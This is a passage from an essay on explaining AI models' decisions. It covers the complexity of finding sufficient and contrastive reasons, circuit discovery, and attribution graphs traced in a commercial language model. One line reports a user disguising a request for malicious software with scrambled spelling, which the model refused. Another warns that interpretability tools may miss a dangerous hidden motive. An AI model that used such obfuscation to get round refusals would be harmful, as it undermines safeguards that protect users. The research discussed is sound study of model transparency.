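Engineers could make explanation easier by using simpler models. Rudin argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data come as a table with meaningful entries, as on a loan form. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool with a questionnaire of more than 130 items, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts new arrests about as accurately. Anyone can apply the rules in a few seconds and see which one led to a prediction.

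Slack and colleagues' three types of model all classified the test data perfectly, so the neural network's extra operations only made it harder to follow. But the researchers had deliberately chosen easy data. Sarkar mentions more realistic cases, including a model by Caruana that predicts which patients will return to hospital and a scoring system by Ustun and Rudin that screens people for sleep apnea.

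Where Rudin is right, the growth that Lanovaz describes is optional. A bank that replaces three rules with a large network makes its decisions harder to explain and may gain nothing.

This reply probably does not extend to language models. An entry such as "debt" already has a meaning, but a single token or pixel usually carries very little information, so a short list of rules about tokens would have little information to use. Suzuki and Wang point out that programs did not generate text well until large language models were developed. They suggest that no short program will ever match these models, but concede that no calculation can confirm this. Sarkar also doubts that engineers can always use Rudin's approach.

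Sarkar expects that explanations will not keep up with the growing complexity of models. He sees an explanation as a compressed version of what happened inside the model. Because too much information overwhelms people, explanations cannot get much longer, so they must leave out more as models grow. In his view, knowing all the parameters does not help much, since somebody still has to summarise them.

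The argument assumes that the details an explanation leaves out matter. But in the network that always refuses, none of the 70 billion parameters makes it treat one applicant differently from another. In a large model, the fact and the foil may also share nearly all of their computation, which a contrastive explanation can skip. Sarkar is probably right that explanations of the whole computation lose more detail as models grow, but explanations of why a model gave one response rather than another need not lose more.

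Sarkar also thinks that explanations failing to keep up with complex algorithms may be less of a problem than it seems. Models can be useful before anyone can explain them, and even if they are wrong. Astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Explanations also cost money, because they take labour and computing power. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which users of everyday tools, such as recommender systems and search suggestions, seldom felt the need for an explanation. A person whose program corrects most of the spelling errors in a document can fix the rest herself without knowing why the program missed them.

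This is persuasive for spelling, where users can see the errors and correct them easily, but an applicant who is refused a loan often cannot tell whether the lender made an error. Sarkar accepts that explanations are important when errors have serious consequences, and he notes that the same general model may be used in both kinds of role. A bank might use one language model to correct its letters and to assess loan applications, and would have chosen it as much for its price and performance on the letters as on the loans.

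## How much computation it takes to find an explanation

Even a short explanation can be hard to find. If a loan form has 30 answers, the obvious way to find the shortest reason for a refusal is to try the 1.07 billion subsets of those answers, starting with the smallest. Computer scientists have proved which kinds of model allow a faster method. If Lanovaz means that explanations take more work to find as machines grow, these theorems are probably the best mathematical support for his claim.

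### Two kinds of reason

Take a model *f* and an input *x*, and let *S* be a set of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define two kinds of reason. *S* is a sufficient reason for the response if

*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *z*,

so the features in *S* fix the response whatever the others are. *S* is a contrastive reason if

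*f*(*z* on *S*, *x* elsewhere) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *z*,

so changing only features in *S* can change the response.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who owns a home, and also everyone who has a guarantor and has never missed a payment. It refuses an applicant who has never missed a payment but has neither a home nor a guarantor. "No home and no guarantor" is a sufficient reason, because the lender would refuse her whatever her payment record. "No home" and "no guarantor" are each a contrastive reason, because changing either one would get her approved.

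If there are more than two responses, the second definition does not depend on the foil, and neither do counterfactual explanations. To make it depend on the foil, we would have to replace "≠ *f*(*x*)" with "= the foil". This makes no difference for models with two responses, which most of the theorems below concern.

The two kinds of reason can differ greatly in length, even for the same response.

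| Function and input | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 101 inputs, 51 of them ones | 51 features | 1 feature |
| OR of *n* inputs, all ones | 1 feature | *n* features |
| Parity of *n* inputs | *n* features | 1 feature |

In the majority vote, with 51 of the 101 inputs equal to 1, fixing all 51 of them guarantees the result. Fixing only 50 does not, because the other 51 inputs could all be 0. But changing a single 1 to 0 reverses the result. The OR function responds with 1 if at least one input is 1, so fixing any one of the inputs that are 1 guarantees the response, and changing the response requires setting every input to 0.

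The parity lender approves an application when the number of yes answers is even. Its contrastive reasons are as short as possible, but they tell the applicant very little, because every answer on her form is an equally good reason. In the majority vote, the short reason at least rules out the 50 zeros.

Running the model on a single altered input is enough to prove that a contrastive reason is correct. Confirming a sufficient reason by trial requires running the model on every combination of values for the remaining features, which is about 10¹⁵ runs for the 50 zeros in the majority vote. We can skip these runs only because we know how a majority vote works.

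### Trees, linear models and networks

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if such an algorithm solves every case of it. They sort the harder problems into classes, three of which matter here.

- A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if both are true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe there is none.
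- Σ₂ᴾ (Sigma-2-P) contains the problems that would be in NP if one could get the answers to other NP problems for free.
- NPᴾᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if one could find out for free whether most of the possible inputs to a program produce a given response.

Decision trees show why contrastive reasons can be easier to find than sufficient ones. Each leaf with the opposite response has a list of the answers that the applicant would have to change to get there. The shortest list is her smallest contrastive reason, and a computer can find it by going through the leaves once. A sufficient reason has to rule out every leaf with the opposite response, so it must include at least one answer from each list. For the applicant without a home or guarantor, one list contains only "no home" and the other only "no guarantor". Either answer is a contrastive reason by itself, but a sufficient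 reason must include both.

The hitting-set problem is to find the smallest set that includes something from every list, and it is NP-complete. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-complete for a decision tree. It is easier for a linear model, which adds up points for each answer. The bank can sort the answers by how strongly they supported the decision and take them from the top until the remaining answers could no longer reverse it.

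Neural networks are harder than both because they can encode any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A unit that computes max(0, *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) outputs 1 only if all *n* inputs are 1. Combining such units can turn any logical formula into a network. Deciding whether the network ever outputs 1 then means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

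Barceló and colleagues' results on the two searches concern the exact question of whether there is a reason with at most *k* features.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
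| Count the approved forms that share certain answers | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly check a counterexample, and #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. A bank that replaces a linear model with a neural network makes three of these four tasks harder in the worst case. Replacing the linear model with a tree makes one task harder and another easier.

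Barceló and colleagues also compare larger and smaller networks, which Lanovaz's article does not. Using a finer classification of hard problems, and assuming that its classes are distinct, they show that the smallest contrastive reason is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even if the network has only one hidden layer.

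Contrastive reasons in a network are hard to find only when they are long, because a computer can always find a very short one by trial. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, it takes 1,000 runs of the network to test whether changing a single feature is enough to change the answer. Trying every set of five would take about 8 trillion runs. Sufficient reasons are different, because even a proposed one with a single feature may be hard to check.

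### Reasons that cannot be shortened

One can also settle for a sufficient reason that may not be the smallest but stops being sufficient if any of its features is removed. A simple algorithm finds such a reason by starting with all the features and going through them in turn, dropping each one if the rest are still sufficient. This takes only *n* checks, one for each feature, because adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient. If the algorithm could not drop a feature earlier, it therefore cannot drop it later, when fewer others are left.

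The resulting explanation may be much longer than necessary. Suppose the lender approves anyone who answers yes to question 1, or to all of questions 2 to 100, and an applicant answers yes to everything. If the algorithm drops question 1 first, it must keep the other 99 answers, but if it leaves question 1 until last, it keeps only that answer.

The whole search takes polynomial time for decision trees because each check is easy, but for neural networks each check is a hard problem of its own. Programs called verifiers try to solve it by calculating the range of outputs a network can produce. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiny network with three inputs, where the second and third are fixed at 1 and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden unit then has a value between 3 and 5. In the last layer, the score for the first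 class lies between 15 and 22, and the score for the second between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are a sufficient reason for the second class.

In larger networks the ranges get wider at each layer and may overlap even if the response never changes, so the verifier needs much more computation to prove that it doesn't. Bassan, Elboher and their colleagues reduce this computation by merging units that behave similarly and keeping track of the error this could cause. Any sufficient reason for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original. If no sufficient reason for the smaller network is short enough, the program makes the network a little larger and tries again.

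For images, these methods usually guarantee less than the definition requires. They prove that no small change to the other pixels would alter the response, but they don't rule out that replacing those pixels entirely would.

### Reasons with exceptions

A reason that allows no exceptions may be too long to use. A probabilistic sufficient reason can be shorter because it only has to preserve the response with some chosen probability, such as 95%. In the majority vote, 51 ones are needed to guarantee the result, but fixing 16 of them gives the same result 95.9% of the time if the other inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

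Shorter reasons of this kind generally take more computation to find. If we add one of the zeros to the 16 ones, the probability falls to 94.9%, so a set of 17 features fails although 16 of them were enough. An algorithm that drops one feature at a time can therefore get stuck. Arenas and others proved in 2022 that, for a decision tree, it is NP-hard to find even a probabilistic reason that can't be shortened by dropping features, whether or not it is the smallest. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) that finding the smallest one is NPᴾᴾ-hard for neural networks.

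A much weaker requirement is that the response stay the same when the other features take one fixed set of values, such as black for every other pixel. Checking a proposed reason then takes a single run of the machine, but finding the smallest reason is still NP-complete. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the number of candidates.

Rough answers are hard to guarantee too. According to the same paper, unless common assumptions about these classes are wrong, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient reason for a network's response that is within a factor of about √*n* of the smallest, where *n* is the number of features. With 10,000 features, a polynomial-time algorithm might return a reason roughly 100 times as long as necessary.

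*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) proves a similar result for probabilistic reasons in a single decision tree. In one tree with 10,000 features, ten answers might be enough to preserve the response 75% of the time. In another with as many features, any set that preserves it even 25% of the time might need at least 9,990 answers. Loosely, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell such trees apart. This result needs a slightly stronger assumption than that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

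### Which features matter on average

Bassan, Huang and Katz show that each of these searches looks for the smallest set *S* of features for which some score *v*(*S*) is at least δ. For a sufficient reason, *v*(*S*) is the probability that the response stays the same when the features in *S* keep their values. For a contrastive reason, it is the probability that the response changes when those features vary. The difficulty of the search depends largely on how *v*(*S*) changes as *S* grows.

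Adding a feature can lower the score for a single response, as the extra zero did in the majority vote, but it never lowers the average score over all inputs. Dropping features one at a time therefore works for global reasons, which only have to reach the chosen probability on average. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. If the features are also independent, a similar algorithm finds a global contrastive reason that is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. No such limit is possible for a single response, even if the dataset contains only one input.

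Explaining a model's responses in general is easier than explaining one of them because these global explanations are much weaker than the ones Rao studied. They list the features that usually determine the response, but not what the response will be. A bank could learn that income and debt determine 95% of its decisions, but an applicant would not learn why it refused her. If the bank wanted an explanation with no exceptions, the only global sufficient reason that could not be shortened would be the list of all features that ever affect a decision, which might be everything on the application form.

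### Finding circuits

An explanation can also point to parts of the network instead of parts of the input. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour by itself. Adolfi and colleagues studied the search for circuits in ordinary layered networks, which language models also contain.

Finding the smallest circuit that gives the same response as the whole network to one input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match the network on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. So global circuits are harder to find than local ones. This reverses the result for average reasons, because a global circuit allows no exceptions. The difficulty remains in shallower networks and under all five kinds of approximation considered. Finding the smallest set of neurons whose removal would change a response is also NP-hard.

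Some less ambitious searches are easy, such as finding a circuit that contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. Suppose we remove a network's neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right response and the empty one presumably does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must make the response wrong. A computer can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the circuit left just before that point may still include thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

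*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much the standards can differ. Its toy network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. The first component outputs *x*₂, the second and third both output *x*₁, the fourth and fifth both output the parity of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the last always outputs 0. The network's response is the parity of all six outputs, which always equals *x*₂.

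The first five components form a circuit that breaks if we remove the first, although the other four are unnecessary. The first three form a circuit from which we cannot remove any single component, but we can remove the two copies of *x*₁ together. The second and fourth form a circuit that we cannot shorten by removing components, but it is twice as long as the smallest circuit, the first component alone.

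Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of the mixed results in the field. A popular algorithm, published by Conmy and others in 2023, tests components one at a time and removes those that barely affect the behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits that meet the weakest standard. Such circuits can contain unnecessary parts and fail on untested inputs.

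### Worst cases and actual networks

NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases. The networks in these proofs encode logical puzzles chosen for their difficulty, and a network trained to recognise traffic signs may be nothing like them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Computers also solve many large NP-complete problems in practice. Since finding a local circuit is NP-complete, one can translate the problem into a logical formula and use existing programs that are good at satisfying such formulas.

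Adolfi and colleagues reply that we know too little about trained networks to assume they are easy cases, and that the experiments so far suggest they are not. For example, different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of the circuits do not reproduce it faithfully. But this could also be because the methods are crude, so it does not show that a better method would need an impossible amount of computation.

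Running times are more direct evidence. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks by removing one component at a time. One version of the search checked each circuit on sample images. The other used a verifier to prove that the circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every image within a small distance of the samples. They then checked how many circuits from the first version also met the second version's standard.

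| Images | Time with samples | Circuits that met the standard | Time with proof | Average components, samples and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 seconds | 19% | 10 minutes | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 seconds | 47% | 50 minutes | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.1 seconds | 28% | 17 minutes | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 0.01 seconds | 10% | 3 minutes | 5.8 and 6.8 |

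The guarantee made the explanatory circuits much slower to find but only slightly larger. In some runs, the researchers showed that a circuit was the smallest possible because its size matched a lower limit. To calculate this limit, they looked for small groups of components such that every valid circuit must include at least one component from each group, then solved the resulting hitting-set problem.

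These are small problems by current standards. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, counting the three colours separately. The components were single neurons for the digits. For the other images they were filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places, so there were far fewer parts to search. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, though they expect rapid improvement. These results don't suggest that anyone could soon prove a sufficient reason for a language model's answer to a long prompt.

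### Networks that output their own reasons

Engineers can avoid the search by training a network to give a reason along with each response. Bassan, Eliav and Gur added a second output that scores every feature between 0 and 1, and took the features that scored at least 0.5 as the reason. During training, the program runs the network a second time with the other features altered. It then reduces

prediction error + λ × change in the response + ξ × size of the reason,

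where λ and ξ are numbers that the engineers choose. A larger ξ produces shorter reasons that fail more often.

On the photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, the average reason contained 0.46% of the image, and the network produced it in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Three existing search methods took 2 to 4.5 minutes per image on an ordinary network. The first network's reasons held up in 81% of tests, compared with 77% to 91% for the search methods, but its accuracy fell by 4.7%. On handwritten digits, the reasons contained 1.4% of the image and held up in 99% of tests, and accuracy rose slightly.

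This does not contradict the theorems, because the network does not guarantee that its reasons are the smallest or even sufficient. On ImageNet, about one in five failed a test of sufficiency. The test searched for a small change to the other pixels that would alter the response. Such a search can miss a change that exists, so the reasons that passed may not all be sufficient.

The reasons were longer for text. In film reviews, they contained an average of 29% of the words when the test replaced the other words with a placeholder, and 50% when it replaced them with random words. They passed the test in 98% and 96% of cases, respectively, but half a review is a long explanation for calling it negative.

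The method also requires training a new network, which takes about twice as much computation as usual. The reasons explain only the new network's responses, so they don't help an applicant whose bank has already used the old network to refuse her.

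## Explaining a response from inside a large model

A bank can also try to explain the responses of its existing neural network by studying the computation that produces them, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the aim as translating that computation into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers take the network apart, guess what each part does, and test their guesses.

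### Parts that mean something

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a response neuron by neuron. A likely reason for the overlap is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

Early studies of large models examined the networks' own components. In 2023, Lieberum and others at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found the components that pick out the letter of the right answer, but could only partly explain how these components recognise it. In the same year, Zimmermann and others found that people could not interpret the neurons of larger vision models any better than those of smaller ones.

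Researchers then changed the parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations, the numbers its neurons output for a given input, as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Its training reduces

reconstruction error + λ × amount of activity,

where a larger λ leaves fewer items active at once. Many of the items turn out to correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a programming error. Confusingly, researchers call these items features too, although they are inside the network and not in its input. By mid-2024, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sparse autoencoders had extracted features from models with billions of parameters.

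A sparse autoencoder shows what the model represents at a given point, but not how the model computed that representation. A transcoder comes closer to showing how, because it learns to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder's features and trace how one feature affects the next.

### One graph, step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to draw "attribution graphs". In one example, a small 18-layer language model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a probability of 65%.

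Ameisen and colleagues began by building a replacement model. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. They kept the attention layers unchanged and replaced the neurons with a transcoder. Their largest transcoder for this model had ten million features, with about 88 active per token on average.

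On a test set of tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's top choice matched the original's only half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may still compute that output differently.

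With the attention weights fixed, the contributions to each feature and to each token's score simply add up. A feature *i* with activity *a*ᵢ contributes

*a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢₜ

to the score of token *t*, where *w*ᵢₜ is the strength of the connection between them. In the graph for this prompt, one path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

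The full graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program therefore ranks the features by their total influence on the output, counting indirect paths, and deletes the weakest. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group similar features by hand.

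The findings so far describe the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested them on the original model by suppressing groups of features and running it again. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the score of "basketball" but less effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths are separate.

A more convincing test replaces one feature with another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model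 answered "Sacramento".

### Basketball rather than football

An attribution graph starts from the token that the model produced, but one can use the same numbers to answer a contrastive question. By the formula for token probabilities, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores:

*p*(basketball) / *p*(football) = exp((*s*(basketball) − *s*(football)) / *T*).

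The scores of all other tokens cancel out. Contributions add up, so the difference between the two scores is each feature's contribution to "basketball" minus its contribution to "football", summed over all features. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern in the graph.

| Active features | Contribution to "basketball" | Contribution to "football" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports in general | 3 | 3 | 0 |
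| Michael Jordan and basketball | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At a temperature of 1, a score difference of 3 makes "basketball" about 20 times as probable as "football". The general sports features contribute more than half of the score for "basketball" but nothing to the difference. This illustrates Lipton's difference condition, under which a cause with an equal counterpart in the foil doesn't explain the contrast. The same features would help explain why the model wrote "basketball" rather than "the".

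An explanation of a response can leave out many of the model's active features. Lindsey and colleagues report that many of the features active on a typical prompt are "boring". When the prompt is an addition problem, for example, many features represent only the fact that it contains arithmetic, and others make the next token more likely to be a number. The model could not answer without these features, but they don't explain why it gives one number rather than another.

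Ameisen and colleagues traced how the language model Haiku adds 36 and 59. It computes the last digit of the sum along one path and the approximate size along others, then combines the results into 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens. This reasoning seems to explain very well why the model answered 95 rather than 98, but it doesn't predict the result of a second test. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

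*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* studies questions from common benchmarks that language models get wrong. It attributes the difference in score between the wrong token and the right one, which serves as the foil, to parts of the prompt and the model's internal states. It also extends attribution graphs to long prompts.

Some contrasts depend on an inactive feature. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Someone who asks why the model made up an answer rather than declining needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph displays only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by pairing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one of the two. Without the second prompt, they would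 have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this share is hard to quantify and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the prompts, so the share could be quite different for the questions people actually ask a chatbot.

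One common reason the method fails is that it takes the attention weights as given. When Haiku picks "(B) 1945" as the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Lieberum and others had only partly explained how Chinchilla answers this kind of question. Anthropic has since extended the method to recover some of the missing information about attention.

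The transcoder also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. These figures do not measure how much of each model's behaviour the graphs explain, because the size of an error does not determine how much it affects a response. In one case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

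Pruning the graph then removes more. Ameisen and colleagues report that, for a prompt the small model completes with an acronym, the graph's completeness falls as they delete nodes. Completeness is roughly the share of the important influences that come from features still in the graph.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

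Even 27 nodes are several times the five to seven variables Miller thinks people can keep in mind. The diagrams in the two papers are simpler still because the researchers merged nodes into groups and left out the ones they considered boring. They did not measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain.

Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version in which one feature can contribute to many layers, which merged the seven features into a single step. But in the layer-by-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph omits it.

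The interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. To change the model's output, researchers often have to push features well below zero instead of switching them off, and they choose the layers where the effect is largest. The way the intervention works also practically guarantees some of the predicted effects. In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers switched off every feature in turn. The influence that the graphs predicted between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

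### Longer prompts and larger models

Prompt length is probably the more immediate problem. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, so a prompt of ten tokens has about 2,350 active features and at most 2.8 million pairs of them that could be connected. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 235,000 active features and up to 28 billion pairs. A program doesn't have to compute every pair, because it can start from the output and follow only the most influential features backwards, but it has to leave out more as the prompt gets longer.

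Longer responses also take more labour to explain, since each graph explains only one token. Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting some of the checks. At that rate, a reply of 300 tokens would take 300 to 600 hours. Someone with a contrastive question, such as why the model answered "Canberra" rather than "Sydney", may need only the graph for the token where the two answers diverge. But if the model wrote several pages of reasoning before it answered, that graph might lead back to a sentence in the reasoning, and explaining the sentence would take more graphs.

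The computation needed to train a transcoder also grows quickly with the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one high-end chip for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for the version with nine billion. The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters but requires about 18 times as much computation, mostly because they assume that it also needs more features and more training text. This training is done only once for each model, and takes little computation compared with training a leading model.

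It is less clear whether larger models are still harder to explain once a transcoder has been trained. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the small model's, but its reconstruction error was still nearly twice as high. This fits Lanovaz's claim, but the researchers also used different training data and a different penalty for activity, so model size may not be the only cause of the higher error.

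A larger transcoder reduces the error, but Ameisen and colleagues found that its features also tend to be narrower. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all of them. An explanation based on a narrow feature may be correct for one prompt and not apply to the next, even if the model does the same thing in both.

But some results suggest that a model can become easier to explain on a particular task as it gets better at that task, even though there is more of the model to explain. The features for addition were more precise in Haiku than in the small model, and the researchers used Haiku for their main example because the pattern was clearer. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku shares more of its features between languages than a smaller model does. One feature for a concept in every language should be easier to understand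 than a separate feature for each.

### Putting activations into words

Somebody still has to read examples of text and decide what each feature means. Newer tools try to skip this step by having a language model describe the activations. Barez and colleagues discuss an early version, LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to do this.

Activation oracles build on it. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question about them, and answers in ordinary text. Its makers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, for example because they know what instructions the original model had received or which words came next. They then ask it questions that were not in its training. A user could give it the activations from the Dallas prompt and ask which state they represent, and a good oracle would answer "Texas".

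A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words without needing a question about it. It consists of two language models. The first turns the activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that make this reconstruction possible. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but it encodes the activation as a short list of features, which someone then has to label. The natural-language autoencoder's output is text, so it needs no labelling.

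However, readable text can be false. An oracle can infer a plausible answer from the question, and an autoencoder's description can contain false statements that do not prevent the activation from being reconstructed. A person reading "Texas" also learns only what the activation represents, not whether it made the model answer "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", because the model might have used the direct shortcut from Dallas. Finding out would still require an intervention like the one in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California.

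### Catching up

Optimists can point out that much of the work is new and that people still do most of it by hand. Lindsey and colleagues consider their results a lower limit on how useful such methods can be. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders generate attribution graphs for several open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

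Automation would help most with the hours of labelling and grouping features, but it has been difficult so far. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that labels and groups features for short factual prompts on a model with two billion parameters. Its author has little confidence that the program would work on larger models or long chains of reasoning without changes, and had not yet tested the program's output by intervention.

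Another option is to train models that are easier to analyze. Gao and others at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In one task, a model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This is a contrastive question with two possible answers, and the circuit that decides between them is small enough to describe in one sentence. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention component copies this information to the end of the text.

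Sparse models are less capable than ordinary models of the same size. But Gao and others found that a larger sparse model could be more capable and just as easy to interpret, or easier to interpret and just as capable. If this continued, models could grow without becoming harder to explain. So far it has worked only up to tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. As with the networks trained to output their own reasons, interpreting a sparse model explains only that model's responses.

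### Leaving things out

The opposing view is that any human-readable account of a large model must leave out most of what happens in it. Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about the tools, but they provide some of the best evidence for this view. They call the massive complexity behind even simple responses their most consistent finding, and write that apparently only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe it faithfully. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka go further, stating that the size and opacity of models are growing exponentially and outpacing researchers' understanding, though they cite no measurement of this. Barez and colleagues define an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and write more cautiously that it risks widening as models grow.

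Researchers disagree partly because they have different goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims to understand the mechanisms completely, from a pragmatic one, which looks for interventions that help with particular safety problems. The objection about omissions is much more serious for the ambitious approach. It is also serious for anyone who wants to rule something out, because an intervention can show that the Texas features mattered but not that nothing else did. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, and warn that if their methods found no sign of a dangerous motive in a model, there would still be a significant chance that they had missed it.

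Whether a partial account can explain why a model said "basketball" rather than "football" depends on what the account leaves out. If the missing features affect both words equally, omitting them does no harm. The completeness figures for pruned graphs measure influence on the tokens that the model was likely to produce, not on the difference between two of them, so a graph with a completeness of 0.58 might explain nearly all of that difference or hardly any of it. Researchers could find out by pruning features according to their effect on the difference, then reporting how much of it the remaining features explain in models of several sizes.

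## Whether explanations help anyone predict a model

Attribution graphs, descriptions of activations and models' own accounts of their reasons can all be convincing but wrong. Researchers can test how well these explanations help a person or a program predict a model's responses to altered inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. The result means little unless another predictor does the same task without the explanation, because the conversation alone often reveals a lot about how the model will respond.

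### Two misleading names

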